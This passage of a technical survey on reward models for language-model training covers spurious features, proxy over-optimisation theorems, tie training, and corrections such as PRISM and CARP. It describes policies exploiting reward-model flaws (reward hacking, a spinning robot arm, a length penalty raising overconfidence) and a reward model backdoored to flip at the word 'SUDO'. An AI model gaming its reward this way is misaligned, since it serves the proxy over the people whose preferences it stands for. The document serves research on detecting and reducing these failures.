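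For 18 core features, 250 observations and 982 irrelevant features, this rough rule predicts at least one false selection in about 17% of datasets. Su and colleagues found false selections in 25% of noiseless simulations of that size. With 20 core features and 10,000 preference pairs, an irrelevant feature would have to be 22 standard deviations out to be selected, which practically never happens. With 200 core features and 1,000 pairs, the threshold falls to 2.2 standard deviations, and about 2.5% of irrelevant features would exceed it. Shrinkage is therefore a minor problem if people judge by few features, but not if those few are spread over hundreds of coordinates.

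L1-penalised logistic regression, the version suited to preference data, has the same weakness. The L0-constrained method can avoid it when the real effects are strong. Neither method would exclude the spurious feature in the noisy example, because that feature does improve the predictions.

### Fewer features, larger movements

If a sparse reward model keeps a spurious feature, the policy may push that feature further than it would have pushed any feature of a dense model. The earlier proxy reward had correlations of 0.6 with accuracy and 0.8 with length. At a KL divergence of 8 nats, the optimal policy for that proxy makes responses 3.2 standard deviations longer. If the same spurious influence were spread over 16 independent features, each with a correlation of 0.2 with the proxy, the proxy's correlation with accuracy would still be 0.6, but each spurious feature would move by only 0.8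 standard deviations.

If harm grows with the square of each movement, total harm is the same in both cases. If harm grows more steeply, the sparse model does worse, because answers 3.2 standard deviations longer than average probably lie outside the range that annotators compared.

On the other hand, each extra feature is another one that the policy might easily push to extreme values, as Tien and colleagues' robot arm did by spinning. Sparsity helps if it removes the feature that the policy can push furthest. A short list of features is also easier for a person to check.

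### Dropping a core feature

Selection can also remove a feature that matters. If nearly every response in the training data is polite, politeness rarely decides a comparison, and L1 regularisation will probably give it no weight. The reward model then won't penalise the policy if it later stops being polite.

Neglecting a feature does more harm when that feature competes with the rewarded ones. When accuracy and completeness are independent and normally distributed, a reward model that ignores completeness still achieves 71% of the possible gain, and completeness does not change. If the two compete for space and have a correlation of −0.5, completeness falls by half a standard deviation for every standard deviation that accuracy rises.

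*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses outright competition between attributes. In its model, people value all L attributes, but the proxy includes only J of them. Every attribute uses up some limited resource, so they cannot all increase forever. If optimising the proxy leads to a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly, spend the freed resources on a rewarded one, and raise the proxy further.

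Their main theorem also requires that, for any level of true utility, the states that reach it within the resource limit form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must either exceed the resource limit or push true utility below that level. Under this condition, true utility eventually falls below any chosen level if an omitted attribute can go low enough. All of the attributes are things people value, so the theorem covers missing core features but not weight on spurious ones.

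In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth questions how much the theorem explains. Neth gives an example with two attributes, x and y, in which true utility is x + y, resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither attribute can go below zero. Optimizing a proxy that counts only x leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0. True utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the starting point is (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it is (2, 2). If y could go down to −10, true utility would end at about −5.7 from either start. The theorem guarantees a loss only when such low values are possible. Neth also objects that its condition excludes any utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can clearly fail for those functions too.

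Neth's replacement condition is easier to apply. If an attribute omitted from the proxy is above its minimum today, and every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's, then fully optimising the proxy will leave people worse off than doing nothing. Applying this to a language model would mean asking whether an answer with no politeness, or no safety warnings, could ever be better than the reference policy's answers. But KL-regularised training stops well short of full optimisation, so the condition does not show that a given policy has been optimised too far.

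A reward model that includes every core feature can still misgeneralise if its weights are wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider proxies that increase with every attribute people value but trade the attributes off differently than people do. If people find a state very bad, and no attribute can rise from that state without another falling, then some such proxy will lead to it. In their example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but ends up sacrificing satisfaction completely. They prove that such proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them.

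L1 regularisation predictably distorts trade-offs in favour of stronger features. For uncorrelated features with unit variance, it shrinks every weight by the same amount. With λ = 0.2, true weights of 1 and 0.3 become 0.8 and 0.1, so the stronger feature counts eight times as much as the weaker one instead of about three times. Refitting the selected features without a penalty would avoid this.

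One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's two remedies is to forbid the system from changing the omitted attributes. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in true utility. A KL penalty is a poor substitute, because it limits the total change in the policy but not which features change.

Their other remedy is to update the proxy as the situation changes. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the gain in true utility per unit of resource spent on it. Every step increases true utility if the proxy always contains the most sensitive attributes, the system wastes no resources, and each step is small enough. Combining the two remedies, so that at each step the proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes and the others stay fixed, leads to the best achievable state. In a sparse reward model, updating would mean collecting new comparisons and selecting features again, so that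 politeness could regain its weight once impolite answers appeared.

Neth points out that the combined method requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true utility, and that people use proxies because they can't do this. A less demanding version is to stop when things are visibly getting worse and then build a better proxy. This doesn't guarantee reaching the best state, and it works only if someone notices the decline.

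### Sparse reward models in use

The SparseRM experiments went beyond held-out pairs but did not measure the quality of what the trained policies wrote. In each round, the policy produced a correct and an incorrect answer to each question. SparseRM discarded the pairs in which the incorrect answer scored higher, and DPO trained the policy on the rest. The results for Gemma-2-9B were:

| Filter | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
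|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 58.9% | 62.0% |
| Reward model on the whole representation | 78.7% | 59.5% | 64.9% |
| SparseRM | 79.9% | 60.4% | 65.2% |

The safety figures are the share of existing pairs in which the policy assigned a higher probability to the preferred response. The TruthfulQA figure is accuracy on multiple-choice questions. SparseRM did slightly better than the dense reward model, although its accuracy on held-out pairs was the same or slightly lower. Liu and colleagues argue that SparseRM's features change less between the training data and the policy's own responses, and they found higher cosine similarity between the two sets in the sparse space. That would be an advantage, but a spurious feature can be equally stable. The reward model only filtered pairs, so the policy had much less opportunity to exploit its errors than under reinforcement learning.

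The instability experiments all measured accuracy on preference pairs, and none involved training a policy. Liu, Chen and colleagues tried two ways of repairing their reward models. One suppressed selected autoencoder features that were more active in altered pairs. The other left the features unchanged and learned a correction to the score that could use all of them. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF pairs with added phrases. Before any repair, the model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 87.0%.

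| Repair | Altered pairs corrected | Original pairs still right | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress selected features | 25.2% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| Learned correction using all features | 81.3% | 96.1% | 86.4% |

Using more features worked much better here. In a model with 4 billion parameters, suppressing features for the same alteration reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to 57.9%, so those features evidently also helped the model make other judgements. Suppression worked better when the cause was concentrated. In a reward model trained to reverse its preferences at the word "SUDO", it corrected 95.1% of the affected HH-RLHF pairs, compared with 21.3% for the learned correction.

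In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compressed the reward model's internal representation of a response and penalised information that doesn't help to predict preferences, which should remove many irrelevant features. They optimised policies against this reward model and reported less over-optimisation than with a standard one. They assessed the results with a simulated gold reward model and comparisons by GPT-4, both of which are stand-ins for true quality.

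Compression of this kind differs from feature selection because a single compressed number can combine several features. In the example with a noisy core feature, an ideal compression to one number would keep the same mixture as the unpenalised two-feature model, since no other single number predicts true value as well. After the reversal, its correlation with true value would still be slightly negative, at −0.09, compared with −0.90 for the one-feature model.

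## Training data that separates core from spurious features

Feature selection and compression both keep a spurious feature if it helps to predict the training labels. Another approach is to add comparisons in which it doesn't help. Moya and colleagues propose a simple version, called tie training, against the lasting spurious weight that they describe. It has three steps:

1. Collect ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in other respects, such as length or tone.
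2. Pick the "winner" of each tie at random.
3. Add the ties to the ordinary preference pairs and train with the usual loss.

### What random labels do

Suppose two responses are equally accurate, one is a unit longer, and the current model scores the longer one 1 point higher. The preference label is decided by a coin flip. If the longer response is labelled as preferred, a gradient step raises the length weight by 1 − σ(1) = 0.27 times the step size. If the shorter one is, the step lowers the weight by σ(1) = 0.73 times the step size. The average change is a decrease of 0.23 times the step size. For a score lead of m, the average decrease is σ(m) − ½ times the step size, which is zero when m is zero and negative when m is negative. Ties therefore move the length weight towards zero on average. They don't change the accuracy weight, because both responses are equally accurate.

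The same thing shows up in the small-margin equation from earlier, Σw = (2/β)·μ. Random labels make the average feature difference in ties zero, so ties add nothing to μ. If q is the share of ties in the training data, the equation becomes

(Σ + q/(1 − q) · Σ_tie) · w = (2/β) · μ,

where Σ_tie holds the average products of feature differences in the ties. Its only nonzero entries are those between spurious features. This is what it means to say that ties add curvature only along spurious directions: the loss now rises more steeply when a spurious weight moves away from zero. A ridge penalty does something similar to every weight, including the core ones.

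Moya and colleagues derive a formula for the case in which all spurious features vary equally and independently of one another. Let v be the mean squared spurious difference in ties divided by that in ordinary pairs. The overall size of the spurious weights then falls to at most

(1 − q) / (1 − q + q·v)

of its original value. With 25% ties and v = 5, this is 0.75 / (0.75 + 1.25) = 0.375.

| Share of ties | v = 1 | v = 5 |
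|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The reduction is larger if the spurious feature correlates with a core feature. With one feature of each kind and a correlation of 0.9 between them, solving the equation directly gives a factor of 0.10 instead of 0.375. The spurious weight reaches zero only as q approaches 100%, but the model would learn nothing about the core features from a training set made up entirely of ties.

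The general theorem also covers spurious features that correlate with one another, as long as the ties don't strengthen the pull towards those features. The theorem limits the features' combined influence, but not each weight. Suppose length and formatting are both spurious, have a correlation of 0.8, and are unrelated to accuracy. Without ties, a model gives length a weight of 0.5 and formatting a weight of 0. If 25% of the data are ties that vary only in length, with v = 5, the length weight falls to 0.09 but the formatting weight rises to 0.33. Ties that vary both features independently would leave weights of 0.16 and 0.10. The length-only ties would make the model worse in a setting where only the meaning of formatting changed.

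### Ties that differ enough

The size of v matters a great deal. The next table uses the earlier example, where the reward model has a noisy reading of the core feature (noise variance 0.25) and an exact reading of a spurious one. The two features have a correlation of 0.9. The last two columns give the correlation between predicted and true value.

| Training data | Core weight | Spurious weight | Training | Reversed |
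|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.94 | −0.09 |
| 25% ties, made by editing the spurious feature (v = 5) | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 25% ties, found among ordinary pairs | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.94 | −0.09 |

Edited ties almost solve the problem, though the model does slightly worse on the training distribution. Ties that occur naturally among ordinary pairs don't help. When accuracy correlates with length, equally accurate responses tend to have similar lengths, so v is only 0.19. The model's noisy readings of their accuracy also differ, so these ties lower the core weight as well as the spurious one. If the features are normally distributed, both weights shrink by the same proportion, so the ranking of responses doesn't change.

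In this example, it would be useless to train on pairs that annotators mark as equally good, although many annotation forms make such ties easy to collect. Real features are not normally distributed, so the balance is unlikely to be exact, but a developer would still do better to look for equally good pairs with unusually large differences in style.

Moya and colleagues suggest three ways to get ties. If developers know the spurious feature, they can edit it directly. If they only suspect certain features, such as verbosity or formatting, they can rewrite responses to vary each one without changing the content. If they don't know which features might be spurious, they can use responses to other prompts as rough ties. Moya and colleagues leave the systematic construction of ties as an open problem.

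### Results

In linear models with v = 5, the spurious weights shrank as the formula predicts. Ties also improved the core weights, which the correlation between core and spurious features had distorted. As the share of ties grew, the core weights moved about 80% of the way to the values the model learns without spurious features. Ties still helped when the tied options differed slightly in the core features, as long as they differed much more in the spurious ones.

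In the neural-network experiment, Moya and colleagues made each tie by keeping the core features and reversing all the spurious ones, including the shortcut. Without ties, accuracy on pairs where the spurious features conflicted with quality stayed around 25%, regardless of how many pairs the network saw. When ties made up 25% of the training data, it rose to about 70%, and accuracy on the training distribution did not fall. The benefit was small in the smallest datasets and grew with the amount of data. Accuracy was still about 45 percentage points higher when the spurious features agreed with quality than when they conflicted, down from about 70 without ties, so the network still relied on them to some extent.

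There were two kinds of tie for the hotel adviser built on Llama-3.2-1B, and both paired hotels of nearly equal value. In the informative kind, one hotel got the best possible spurious details, such as a large lobby and a new building, and the other got the worst. In the uninformative kind, the spurious details followed each hotel's value, so the two hotels had similar details. Ties appear to have made up 30% of the data, although the paper's notation would make it 70%.

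| Training data | Details as in training | Relation removed | Relation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The middle row is surprising because ties with almost no spurious contrast should hardly change the spurious weights, yet they produced nearly all of the gain in the test with the relation removed. Some of the improvement may come from extra training, since both groups with ties trained on more pairs than the group without. The clearest evidence for the mechanism is therefore the 10-point difference between the two kinds of tie when the relation was reversed.

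Another odd result is that the model with informative ties did better with the relation reversed than with it removed. If it had learned to ignore the details, its accuracy would be the same in both cases. It may have learned to score large lobbies slightly lower. Or randomly assigned details may differ more within a pair than details that follow value, and so add more noise.

### Choosing among ties

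In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) propose two ways to rank ties when a developer has a large pool and can train on only some of them. Training on a tie has no effect if the model already gives both options equal rewards, so ties with larger reward gaps should be more useful.

The first ranks ties by influence, which is the predicted reduction in the model's spurious energy. Spurious energy is the average squared contribution of the spurious features to the reward gaps between ordinary pairs. For a tie with reward gap m, the influence is proportional to

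tanh(m/2) × alignment.

The first factor measures how strongly training on the tie changes the model's weights. Alignment measures whether that change lowers the overall energy after the other weights have adjusted to fit the ordinary pairs. Alignment can have the wrong sign, and the tie then makes the model rely more on spurious features. Picking the ties with the highest influence is optimal as long as their total weight in training is small. With more weight, the effects of the ties start to overlap, because training on one reduces the gap in others like it.

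Calculating influence exactly requires knowing the spurious features and the curvature of the loss. For neural networks, Moya and colleagues approximate the curvature and replace the energy with the average squared reward gap on a separate set of ties.

The second ranking uses only the size of the reward gap, m, which can be computed with one pass through the model and one through the reference policy. If the differences within ties are normally distributed and correlated in the same way as those in ordinary pairs, a tie's expected influence is proportional to m·tanh(m/2). A tie with a gap of 2 then has 76 times the expected influence of one with a gap of 0.2.

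They tested both rankings on Llama-3.2-1B with 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. One task was a new version of the hotel problem, in which each tie paired the better hotel's profile with a copy that had another hotel's spurious details. The other task used pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF in which the safe response always won. The researchers inserted blue diamond emojis, usually more in the safe response, and made ties by deleting the diamonds from a safe response. The table shows accuracy after they reversed the spurious correlation.

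| Ties used | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| 500 chosen at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 with the largest reward gaps | 92.1% | 68.4% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 75.5% |

Training without ties gave 30.5% accuracy on hotels. Selecting ties by reward gap worked better than using 750 random ties, with only 300 ties needed on hotels and 500 on emojis. Ranking ties by influence takes more compute, and it did about as well as selecting by reward gap on hotels and worse on emojis.

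A model that has learned to penalise diamonds would also do well when the correlation is reversed, so Moya and colleagues ran a test in which the spurious features were unrelated to the right answer. With the full pool, accuracy on this test rose from 73.4% to 95.8% for hotels and from 71.1% to 84.0% for emojis. On the training distribution, ties did not reduce accuracy for hotels, but accuracy for emojis fell from 96.1% to 92.6%. Some loss is expected, because diamonds helped predict the winner in the emoji training distribution.

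In a single run with Qwen3-4B, a larger model, 500 selected ties gave 62.6% on the reversed hotels and 500 random ties gave 27.2%.

These figures come from retraining the model from the beginning. Continuing from a model already trained on the ordinary pairs worked better with few ties and worse with many. With 100 ties selected by reward gap, continued training reached 67.3% accuracy on the reversed hotels and retraining reached 55.9%. With all 2,000 ties, continued training reached 80.2% and retraining reached 95.3%. The emoji task showed the same pattern. Continued training with all 2,000 ties improved the model's accuracy but did not make it less sensitive to the spurious details. The squared reward gap between tied hotels rose slightly, from 27.4 to 32.8.

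The method needs fewer training pairs but may not reduce the work, because someone still has to build the whole pool and train a first model on the ordinary data to score it. Training that model adds no work if the developer already has one and has noticed that it prefers long answers. Ranking by reward gap could backfire with messier data, where a large gap between two responses labelled equal may mean that one really is better and the labeller missed it. This cannot happen with the hotels in the controlled tasks, because the researchers know each one's true value.

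### Who decides that two responses are equal

Tie training relies on a judge to decide that two responses are equally good, and that judge may share the annotators' bias. Suppose accuracy and length are independent, and annotators give accuracy a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.3. A judge with the same bias will accept a pair as equal when the longer response is slightly less accurate. The table shows the ratio of the length weight to the accuracy weight after training with 25% ties and v = 5, for judges with different biases.

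| Judge's weight on length | Learned weight on length |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 (same as the annotators) | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 |

Training on ties pulls the reward model towards the standard of whoever judges the ties. It is mainly a remedy for misgeneralisation, and it won't correct bias in the labels if the same people pick the ties and label the ordinary pairs with equal care. But it can reduce that bias if the ties are checked more carefully. For example, annotators might spend a minute on each ordinary pair while an expert spends an hour on each tie. Any bias the expert misses will remain.

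Labelling an edited tie only requires checking that the edit, such as deleting emojis, left the answer's content unchanged, which is easier than deciding whether two separately written answers are equally good.

Instead of flipping a coin for each near-tie, one could ask the judge to pick the slightly better response. This would keep a little information about quality, but the judge's biases are most likely to decide the choice when two answers are almost equally accurate. Even a slight preference for length could make the longer answer win most of these pairs, and training on them would then increase the weight on length.

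### Other kinds of comparison

Ties are one of several kinds of data that can separate core from spurious features. They differ in what someone has to know beforehand.

| Data | What someone has to know or judge |
|---|---|
| Edited ties | Which feature is spurious, and how to change it without changing quality |
| Conflicting pairs, in which the better response has less of the spurious feature | Which feature is spurious, and which response is better |
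| Neutral pairs of responses to other prompts | That both responses are equally useless for this prompt |
| Answers about which features mattered | A list of features, and people's actual reasons |
| Comparisons chosen for disagreement | Nothing about the features, but the pool must contain pairs that separate them |

Conflicting pairs lower the spurious weight more than ties do. If the model scores the response with more of the spurious feature higher by m, a conflicting pair pushes the spurious weight down by σ(m), whereas a tie pushes it down by σ(m) − ½ on average. Unlike a tie, a conflicting pair still pushes the weight down when it is zero, so too many such pairs would teach the reward model to penalise length, which would be a new bias.

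**Neutral pairs** come from RRM, a method that Tianqi Liu and colleagues published in 2025. It takes two responses written for other prompts and labels them a tie for the current one, without anyone having to name a spurious feature. Moya and colleagues note in *Selective Tie Learning* that their theory doesn't cover these pairs, because the two responses can also differ in core features.

How much this matters probably depends on the feature. When neither response answers the question, the two are equally irrelevant but can differ freely in length, as a tie requires. But if one is well reasoned and the other muddled, labelling them equal trains the model to give reasoning less weight. If tied responses differed in core and spurious features in the same pattern as ordinary pairs do, a linear model's weights would all shrink by the same factor and its rankings would not change.

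**Asking people for their reasons** provides information that an ordinary comparison leaves out. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare mushrooms both overall and feature by feature ("Do you prefer the color of mushroom A or mushroom B?"). They trained a linear reward by minimising a weighted sum of the losses for the two kinds of answer.

Peng and colleagues also used the features people didn't mention. Suppose someone prefers a mushroom with toxicity 0 and weight 1 to one with toxicity 10 and weight 2, and mentions only toxicity. The method assumes that weight didn't matter and adds a new pair with the weights swapped, keeping the same winner. With five unmentioned features, swapping them in every combination would give 31 new pairs from one comparison. Peng and colleagues report that the method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons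 than ordinary labels required, in both the mushroom task and a flight-booking task. In a user study, people did not report significantly more effort when asked the extra questions.

For a spurious feature that nobody mentions, training on swapped copies is stronger than tie training. Across a comparison and all its swapped copies, the feature favours the winner exactly half the time. Reversing the sign of its weight therefore leaves the loss unchanged, and since the loss is convex, the best weight is zero. Training this way could even remove a bias that people don't admit to, such as a liking for flattery, though the model would then attribute some of the choices caused by that bias to the features that people did mention.

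People may leave out features that matter. If politeness affects every choice but people mention it in only a tenth of them, the reward model's weight on politeness could fall to about a tenth of the right value. This estimate assumes independent features, small margins and mentions that don't depend on the pair. Swapping features is also much harder in text, because an essay's completeness isn't a separate value that can be exchanged with another essay's, as a mushroom's weight is in a table.

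**Choosing comparisons** can help without any editing. In the first worked example, three reward models agreed about responses A and B but disagreed about C and D. A developer who trains several reward models and asks annotators about the pairs the models disagree on would find C and D without knowing that length was the issue. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti used a similar form of active selection in their grid worlds, and linked the chosen comparisons into one ranking to infer further preferences.

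When length and accuracy are strongly correlated, choosing comparisons in which they are uncorrelated could reduce the data needed roughly fivefold, as calculated earlier. This works only if the available pairs include such comparisons. In Hwang and colleagues' cube tasks, the larger cube had the same colour in every recording, so no choice of comparisons could have separated size from colour. Separating them would have required a new scene with the colours swapped.

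## Removing known biases and checking that they are gone

Tie training changes the comparisons that a reward model learns from. A developer who knows that a reward model favours long answers can instead correct the score or the training objective. Several such corrections do well on the tests their inventors report. It is harder to tell whether the optimised policy has lost the bias, and Lamparth and colleagues prove that the usual tests of reward models cannot show whether it has.

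### Taking a feature out of the score

The simplest correction is a length penalty:

corrected reward = r − λ·length.

Here λ is the penalty per unit of length. In the earlier example, the reward model's weights were 1.0 for accuracy and 0.2 for length. Setting λ to 0.2 would cancel the length weight, but 0.5 would leave a weight of −0.3 and favour terse answers.

Projection estimates the size of the correction from data. The developer lists some features, takes a fixed set of prompts and responses (the audit distribution), and regresses the reward model's scores on the features. Lamparth and colleagues call the resulting coefficients the linear reliance,

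g = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ · E[φ·r].

Projection then subtracts the part that belongs to the unwanted feature i:

corrected reward = r − gᵢ·φᵢ.

If we repeat the regression on the corrected reward, the coefficient for feature i is exactly zero and the others are unchanged. This always follows from the arithmetic, so the zero is no evidence that the correction worked.

Real reward models are not exact weighted sums of the listed features. If they were, g would equal those weights on every distribution, and the coefficient would stay at zero everywhere. Suppose that, for one prompt, the score is accuracy + 0.2·length + 0.1·length², where accuracy and length are independent and standard normal across the audit responses. The slope on length is then 0.2, and projection removes it but leaves the squared term. Among responses that are on average two standard deviations longer, the corrected reward still rises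 by 0.4 for each standard deviation of length.

An incomplete list of features causes a different error. For example, a perfect reward model might score only accuracy, which is missing from the list and has a correlation of 0.5 with length. The regression then gives length a coefficient of 0.5, and projection produces accuracy − 0.5·length. The result is uncorrelated with length on the audit distribution, but its correlation with true value drops from 1 to 0.87. If the policy learns to vary length independently of accuracy, the correction simply penalises long answers.

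It also matters whether the regression pools responses to different prompts. Hard questions get longer answers than easy ones, but a policy only chooses between answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend measuring scores and features relative to the average for each prompt.

### Several shortcuts at once

PRISM builds the correction into training and handles several features together. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, measured length and vocabulary with simple rules and had GPT-4o rate other attributes, such as sycophancy, from 0 to 10. They then added two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss:

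−log σ(reward gap − λ₁·K) + λ₂·(sum of squared correlations).

K measures how similar the two responses in a pair are on the listed shortcuts. It is a weighted average of exp(−difference²/width²) over the shortcuts, where each value is 1 when the responses match and near 0 when they differ greatly. Subtracting λ₁·K from the reward gap means the model needs a larger gap to reach the same loss when shortcuts cannot explain the preference. The effect is small because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1. With λ₁ at 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, a pair that matches on every shortcut produces a gradient about 7.5% larger than without the term.

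The other term penalises any correlation between the reward and each shortcut within a training batch. It probably has the larger effect, but its success depends on which attributes are listed as shortcuts. The attributes that GPT-4o rated include creativity and helpfulness, and a reward model uncorrelated with helpfulness would be of little use.

PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses, compared with 87.0% for the best earlier method in the comparison. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of responses as well as their correctness, it averaged 71.0%, against 70.1% for the next best model. Ye and colleagues report that the scores PRISM gave responses on RM-Bench had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Policies built with PRISM, through best-of-8 selection and DPO, had higher win rates than those built with the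 other reward models they tried.

The RM-Bench results cast some doubt on the near-zero correlations. In that benchmark's hard comparisons, the wrong response has the more elaborate style. PRISM was right in 46.9% of these and 90.6% of the easy comparisons, and five of the twelve other models did better than PRISM on the hard ones. PRISM evidently still favours the more elaborate of two answers to the same prompt. A penalty on correlations across a batch could miss this, since a batch mixes different prompts.

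### Rewarding answers that fit the prompt

CARP does not need a list of biases. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a good answer should reveal what the question was. They trained a small decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from a sparse representation of the response. The training set had 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from different language models. Padding and flattery vary between responses to the same prompt, so they should be little help in reconstructing it.

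The decoder's squared error, s, is low when a response fits its prompt. CARP puts it into the preference loss:

−log σ(reward gap + k·(s(preferred) − s(rejected))).

With an ideal fit, the learned reward equals the ordinary one minus k·s, so a response loses reward for straying from the prompt.

Lu and colleagues tested the decoder on 300 responses they had rewritten to be longer or more sycophantic. The original had a lower error than the rewrite in 87.7% of cases. The decoder's accuracy at distinguishing preferred responses from rejected ones was 48.7%, no better than guessing. They take this as a sign that the error provides information that preference labels do not. It also means that the error alone is not enough to distinguish a good answer from a bad one.

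The table shows RewardBench accuracy for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is the method described earlier, which uses responses to other prompts as ties.

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.4% | 63.4% | 89.7% | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| RRM | 97.2% | 68.0% | 81.0% | 91.4% | 85.9% |
| CARP | 94.7% | 68.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% | 86.8% |

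With the 2-billion-parameter model, RRM had a higher weighted average (75.5%) than CARP (74.5%). Under best-of-8 selection, CARP's answers were 3% shorter than the standard model's. The win rate against GPT-4 stayed at 41.0%, and the length-adjusted win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%. In a direct test on longer and shorter versions of the same answer, the standard model apparently chose the shorter one only 24.6% of the time, while CARP chose it 48.0% of the time.

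CARP's design lowers its safety scores because a refusal departs from what a harmful prompt asks for, and so looks like a poor fit. Lu and colleagues switch off the extra term when the preferred response's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than 0.005. They also warn that a false answer can fit its prompt well.

The published settings suggest that CARP may act more like a filter on the training data than the gentle score adjustment its description implies. For the larger model k is 64,000, so a difference in error just below the cut-off shifts the reward gap by 320 points. If such differences are common, pairs in which the preferred response fits the prompt slightly worse have almost no effect on training, while those in which it fits better have their full effect.

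### What can happen when a bias is removed

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies, one optimised against the original reward and one against the corrected reward. They check whether true reward changed, and whether the average of any spurious feature other than the one the correction targets changed.

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
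|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Unchanged | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

One of their numerical examples shows how a correction can move an untouched feature. The proxy reward is 0.5·length + confidence + accuracy, and true reward is accuracy. Among the reference policy's responses, length has a correlation of −0.6 with confidence and −0.4 with accuracy, and confidence and accuracy are unrelated. With normal features and β = 1, the optimal policy's averages, in standard deviations from the reference policy, are:

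| Reward | Length | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Length removed | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Accuracy improves, but confidence also rises, so this is a contaminated success. The reward's weight on confidence is 1 in both rows. Confidence rises because the weight on length had favoured long answers, which tended to be less confident. "Substitution" can therefore happen without the reward model shifting any weight to a new feature.

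The correction can also change the strength of optimisation. Removing length raises the reward's standard deviation from 1.12 to 1.41, and the KL divergence at the same β rises by 60%. In other cases, removing a feature lowers the standard deviation and weakens optimisation. Part of any change in the policy may come from this change of scale, so Lamparth and colleagues suggest a version of the projection that restores the original standard deviation.

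The effect of the correction can also depend on the audit distribution, meaning the responses used to estimate the reliance on length. In a simulated example with a squared length term, the estimate was 1.0 on a set of responses of average length, and the correction lowered true reward by 0.10. On responses 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the estimate was −1.4, and the correction raised true reward by 0.14.

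### Why an audit cannot tell these outcomes apart

Auditors calculate ranking accuracy, win rates on fixed pairs and correlations between score and length from the audit distribution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no metric of this kind can distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response.

The proof is a construction. The proxy reward is length + confidence + accuracy, the true reward is accuracy, and the correction removes length. On the audit distribution all three features are independent. The table shows four reference policies that a developer might train with this reward, again with β = 1. (The proof allows any small positive number where the table has 0.1.)

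| Length–confidence correlation | Length–accuracy correlation | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same reward model, correction and audit responses, so the audit scores are identical. The reference policy's correlations determine the outcome, but the audit never samples that policy.

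The third column shows that confidence falls from 1.5 to 1.0 in the two middle rows, so the policy exploits confidence less than before. Under the definitions, this reduced bias still counts as "substitution", because any change in another spurious feature does, in either direction. This is a weakness in the definitions, but the theorem does not depend on it. If the length–confidence correlation in those rows were −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5 and the proof would still hold.

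The theorem applies only if the audit responses don't come from the reference policy, which is the case in standard benchmarks. If they do come from it and β is known, an auditor can estimate what the optimised policy would do by weighting each response by exp(reward/β). This works only for mild optimisation. With normally distributed rewards, reweighting to a KL divergence of 2 nats reduces the effective sample size to about 1/55 of the actual size, and reweighting to 8 nats reduces it to about 1/9,000,000.

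Rankings also don't capture the scale of the reward. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as halving β. Lamparth and colleagues cite a practical failure from a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues, in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy under PPO.

The matching positive theorem shows that an evaluator can identify the outcome by measuring true reward and every listed spurious feature on the outputs of both optimised policies. This nearly restates the definitions, because the outcomes are defined by exactly those quantities, but it is useful for identifying what developers should measure. The theorem assumes that they have a correct list of spurious features and a way to measure true reward.

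### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

To see whether substitution happens in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an open 8-billion-parameter reward model. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 reward points per 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the 8-point penalty.

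| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
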